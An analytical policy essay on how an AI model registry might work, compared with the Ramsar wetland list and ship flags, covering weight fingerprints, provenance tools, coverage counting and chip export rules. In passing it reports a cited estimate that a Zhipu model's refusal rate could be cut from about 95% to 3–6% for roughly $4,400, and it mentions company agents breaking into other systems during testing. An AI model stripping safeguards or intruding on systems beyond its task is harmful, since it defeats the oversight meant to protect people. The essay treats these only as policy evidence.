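Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced a further-trained version, K3.1 Pro, in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the new version outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index of overall ability. The European rule would treat the two versions as a single model because Moonshot did the extra training itself. This makes sense for a law mainly concerned with who bears the duties, since the same company bears them either way. The rule would work badly for a list, because readers would want to know that the model had become much more capable.

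A worse flaw in tests based on computing power is that they can miss cheap but dangerous changes. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the House report includes an estimate that for about $4,400 someone could cut the rate at which the strongest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu refuses requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. This change would fall far short of both the threshold of a third of the original computing and the 20% threshold. If Zhipu had registered the model with an accurate description of its safeguards, the altered version would need no new entry under either rule, even though the description would no longer be true of it.

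A registry could require a new entry whenever a model's behaviour changes in ways that affect safety. This would resemble Ramsar's concept of ecological character, which can deteriorate even when a wetland stays the same size. But someone would have to test each version, and people who remove a model's safeguards would be the least likely to register the result voluntarily.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The new model has its own weights and may have a different size and design, so it needs its own entry. It is harder to decide whether the entry should name the model that produced the training data. In September 2026 American security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run large distillation campaigns against American models. A company that had done this without permission would be very unlikely to admit it on a voluntary form.

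### What a fingerprint can settle

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 formula produces a 64-character fingerprint for a file of any size. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit of a file produces a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

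If a registry entry included a fingerprint, a number computed from the model's weights file, anyone with a copy of the file could check within minutes that it was the listed model, unaltered. The check would also work for closed models. A developer could give the registry the fingerprint without the weights, and an auditor inside the company could later confirm that the model it had tested was the one registered. Ramsar has no equally exact way to tell from an old information sheet whether a marsh has changed.

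A fingerprint of a model's weights file cannot show how much the file has changed or whether the change matters. It changes whether someone converts the weights to another format or removes every safeguard. Customers who use a closed model over the internet cannot check the fingerprint, because the file never leaves the developer's servers. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the filters and standing instructions that a company adds to its model, which may provide much of its safety.

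Researchers have developed looser comparisons that look in the weights for signs that one model was derived from another. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples a small part of each file and measures how closely the patterns match. A compressed copy of a model by the French company Mistral scored 0.998 against the original, where 1 is a perfect match, and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. In a test of 15 models of known history against 8 possible parents, the tool named the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and reported none of the other 107 pairs as related. The sample is small, and the tool would probably do worse on models whose makers wanted to hide their origins.

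*Witness Overlap* (2026) describes another method, which works out which of two related models came first. Even with every model in three families compressed, the method found all three original models and correctly identified the direction of all 37 parent–child links.

| What someone did to the model | Cryptographic fingerprint | Statistical comparison of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the file | Identical | Match |
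| Compressed it | Different | Usually a match |
| Trained it further | Different | Usually a match, weaker after heavy training |
| Merged it with others | Different | Can estimate the mixture if the parents are known |
| Distilled it into a new model | Different | No link visible |

Distillation leaves no trace in the weights that these methods can find, and Bin Adil and Aamir warn that a determined person can also disguise a copy. The methods also need access to the weights, so an outsider cannot use them to identify the model inside a closed product. The discovery in Cursor's case depended on a slip that left the Kimi model's name in plain text in the traffic from Cursor's software, where a developer found it within hours of the launch, VentureBeat reported.

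Statistical evidence also leads to disputes that a registry would have to settle. In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu model from Qwen. The two models had a similarity score of 0.927, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, and the analysis later disappeared from the internet. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed link, so their tool returns no verdict in doubtful cases. A registry that took the same approach would leave some derivatives unidentified.

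For now, most information about which model descends from which comes from the people who upload them. Hugging Face held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and an earlier study found that more than 60% named no parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes a map with models as points and the changes that turned one into another as arrows, but most of it is still blank. The House committees recommend a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product. Ramsar did not need this groundwork, because nobody has to prove which river a delta belongs to before listing it.

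### Ten models out of twelve, or out of 1,012

Suppose developers have registered ten of the world's twelve leading models, or 83%. Suppose also that those ten are closed, the other two are open-weight, and other people have made 500 derivatives of each open-weight model. Counting the derivatives, there are 1,012 models, and the registry lists about 1% of them.

| Rule for counting (invented numbers) | Listed | Should be listed | Coverage |
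|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models only | 10 | 12 | 83% |
| Every model, including derivatives | 10 | 1,012 | 1% |
| Leading models and the 10 most dangerous derivatives | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Every model, after the two missing developers join | 12 | 1,012 | 1.2% |
| The same, if one entry covers a whole family | 1,012 | 1,012 | 100% |

All of these figures are correct, but each measures something different. The 1% is a poor measure of risk, since most of the 1,000 derivatives might be compressed copies or versions trained to write poetry. The 83% is also misleading, because the two missing models are the ones whose use nobody can monitor. The third row is the most useful, but someone would have to test all the derivatives to find the ten that matter.

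The last two rows describe the same registry. When the two developers join, coverage is 1.2% or 100%, depending on whether a family entry counts for its members. Changing the counting rule adds no information about the derivatives. A registry that published the 100% figure without explaining the rule would mislead readers, even if every entry were accurate.

The number of wetlands that qualify for the Ramsar list is also unknown, but it is finite and changes slowly. Leaving one wetland off the list does not create more unlisted wetlands, whereas a single gap in a registry's coverage of open-weight models can grow after the registry opens. The official American testing framework has this gap by design, because it excludes open models and, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, disclaims any intention to restrict them after release.

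### Prestige for marshes, scrutiny for models

Governments gain prestige by listing wetlands they are proud of. An AI company that listed a model would invite questions about something officials consider potentially dangerous. In the earlier example of a government with three wetlands, each listing earned 2 units of prestige before subtracting any burden, but for a hazardous model that figure might be negative.

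McKernon and colleagues expect developers to have reasons not to report, including the time it takes and the wish to avoid further regulation, which is partly why their design includes fines and buyer checks. If companies stay away to avoid scrutiny, a voluntary registry would probably have worse coverage than the Ramsar list, and the models that raise the most awkward questions would be missing most often.

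Cursor's launch shows the same reluctance on a small scale. The company presented Composer 2 as proof that it could do serious research of its own, and mentioning Kimi would have weakened that impression. Moonshot, which developed Kimi, publicly congratulated Cursor, said it was proud to have provided the foundation, and stated that Cursor's use of the model was authorised (Willison 2026 reproduces the statement). Disclosure helped Moonshot but hurt Cursor, so a registry might learn more about derivatives from the original developers, when they know about them, than from the people who made them.

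Companies get some prestige from being at the frontier, which is why they advertise their models' scores. Six of them signed the Joint Commitment at the White House, in front of the press. An exclusive list of the world's most capable models might attract entrants in the same way. But prestige would not help with models that companies use only internally, where there are no customers to impress, or with the part of the form that asks what could go wrong.

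Listing also serves a different purpose, since Ramsar is meant to protect wetlands from damage, while an AI registry would be meant to protect people from harm involving the models. Partial success is therefore less useful for an AI registry in some cases. If a government looks after ten of twelve important marshes, the birds have ten good places to feed. If ten of twelve models with strong hacking abilities have reliable safeguards, a criminal can use one of the other two. A registry with coverage as good as Ramsar's could therefore be much less effective against deliberate misuse than Ramsar is at protecting wetlands.

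This reasoning doesn't apply to accidents. When a company's own agents break into another organisation's systems during a test, the remedy is better monitoring at that company. Each company that improves its monitoring reduces the total number of accidents, whatever the others do, so a registry that covered only the ten closed models could still help prevent them.

### Entries that age in months

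Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after Kimi K3. At that pace, a developer would release 24 versions in the six years that Ramsar allows between updates to a wetland's entry. Even with the two updates a year that McKernon proposes, a model registry would leave readers several months behind.

McKernon and colleagues considered quarterly updates, which a US agency had proposed in 2024, but rejected them because they would constantly burden companies and add little. Their compromise seems reasonable for models that change slowly, but Moonshot's pace suggests that any fixed schedule would work poorly. Requiring an update at each release would work better, and developers already prepare documents for a launch. However, a company could still change a closed model without changing its name.

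A published open-weights file never changes, so a registry entry tied to its fingerprint stays accurate about that file, whereas a description of a wetland goes out of date as the wetland changes. The entry would still become incomplete as people discovered new abilities and weaknesses in the model and made more derivatives of it. But a registry that treated each published file as a separate historical record would have fewer outdated entries than the Ramsar List.

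Old entries would also stay relevant for longer than the pace of releases suggests. DoorDash, another company in the House investigation, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each with at least $5,000 in running costs. It told the committees that it could switch away from most uses almost at once, but replacing one model embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. Two newer versions could appear in that time while the old one is still in use. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models would take years and cost taxpayers billions. Given DoorDash's answer, that looks high for a company like it, but power grids and hospitals may find removal much harder.

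### What does not move

Most of these problems concern open-weight models. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so it has a responsible party and a definite version, just as a wetland has a government and a boundary. The Ramsar comparison therefore holds fairly well for closed models, and a company that owns its servers should find it easier to follow through on its commitments than a ministry that must persuade farmers and cities.

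Theft could turn a closed model into an open one overnight, and companies scored worst on protecting weights in the audit of their White House pledges. The argument also weakens over time because open-weight models catch up. The House chairmen write that in September 2026 an American developer judged Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable at building cyberattacks to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. If this is typical, keeping a dangerous ability behind a closed model's servers delays its spread by months. That may give banks and power companies enough time to fix the weaknesses it could exploit, but a registry of closed models would miss the ability once it became freely available.

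Companies are easier to watch than states. Ramsar has 172 members, but perhaps only a dozen or two companies can train a frontier model. They have offices, shareholders, insurers and employees who may speak out. A small registry staff could know every developer and notice when one was missing, which Ramsar's staff cannot do for wetlands. But with so few developers, two refusals would leave a large gap.

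Training a frontier model requires large numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, and the US government has come to rely on this. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued a rule to stop foreign companies from getting round chip limits by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). Chinese companies had been doing this because the earlier rules limited where chips could go more than who could use them remotely.

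Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries. The test is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule through a subsidiary in Singapore. The threshold is 12 million units of the official measure of chip performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

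The same rule formally abolished an export control category for model weights, which a Biden administration rule had created in January 2025. American law therefore has a detailed system for tracking chips and their users but no standing equivalent for weights, although the Commerce Department used other powers against Mythos in June. Abolishing the category does not prove that officials think weights are impossible to control, because industry had protested against the whole 2025 rule and the Trump administration had stopped enforcing it months after it appeared.

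A registry could use computing power in a similar way. Cloud companies could agree to report when a customer has trained a model above some size, without revealing anything else about it. The registry would then have an independent count of the models that ought to be on its list, which Ramsar has never had for wetlands.

This has two limits. Chips can be smuggled or resold, and the new rule adds licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. More seriously, modifying or running a model takes far less computing than training one. Stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, which no cloud company would notice among its ordinary customers. Watching data centres can reveal who is building frontier models, but it would miss most of the 1,000 derivatives in the example above.

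### Ships and their flags

Ship registration may be a better guide than wetland listing to registering things that move. A ship takes the nationality of the state that registers it, and that state must supervise its safety wherever it sails. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its state but does not define the term. Governments drew up a separate treaty on ship registration in 1986, but too few ratified it to bring it into force.

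Shipowners have been free to choose where they register their ships. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage, mostly for owners based elsewhere. Trade unions call such registers flags of convenience, because owners often pick them for low taxes and light rules on crews. If several countries set up registries of AI models, developers could do the same, and moving a release to a foreign subsidiary is easier than re-registering a tanker. McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries might recognise each other's registrations so that companies don't have to file the same details repeatedly. Judging by shipping, countries should first agree on minimum checks, because otherwise the most lenient registry is likely to set the standard for all.

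Since 1996, large ships on international voyages have had to carry a permanent number issued under the International Maritime Organization's scheme. The number stays with the hull when the ship's name, paint or flag changes. A cryptographic fingerprint cannot identify an AI model in this way, because any alteration to the model changes the fingerprint. Statistical comparisons come closer, since they can identify a model after someone has compressed or retrained it, but they would fail after distillation.

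Inspections matter more than the number. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany in 1978, European governments agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports. Since the agreement took effect in 1982, inspectors have been able to detain an unsafe ship whatever flag it flies, and they publish a ranking of flags by how many of their ships fail. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have ranked well for years. A register can be convenient for owners and still keep up standards, probably because shipowners dislike delays and leave flags whose ships attract inspectors.

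An AI registry would need the equivalent of a port, where commercially useful models have to appear and someone other than the developer can check them. Cloud companies, app stores, Hugging Face and large customers could all serve as one, as Huawei's app store does when it checks Chinese filing numbers.

The parallel with ship registration fails partly because ships must have a flag to trade normally, so their registration record is evidence about a duty with consequences, not a voluntary scheme. A model can also be in thousands of places at once, unlike a ship. Most ships have to enter a port to earn money, but a person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't deal with a business that could check it. Such checks could therefore work well for products that companies sell, but would miss almost all private use of open weights.
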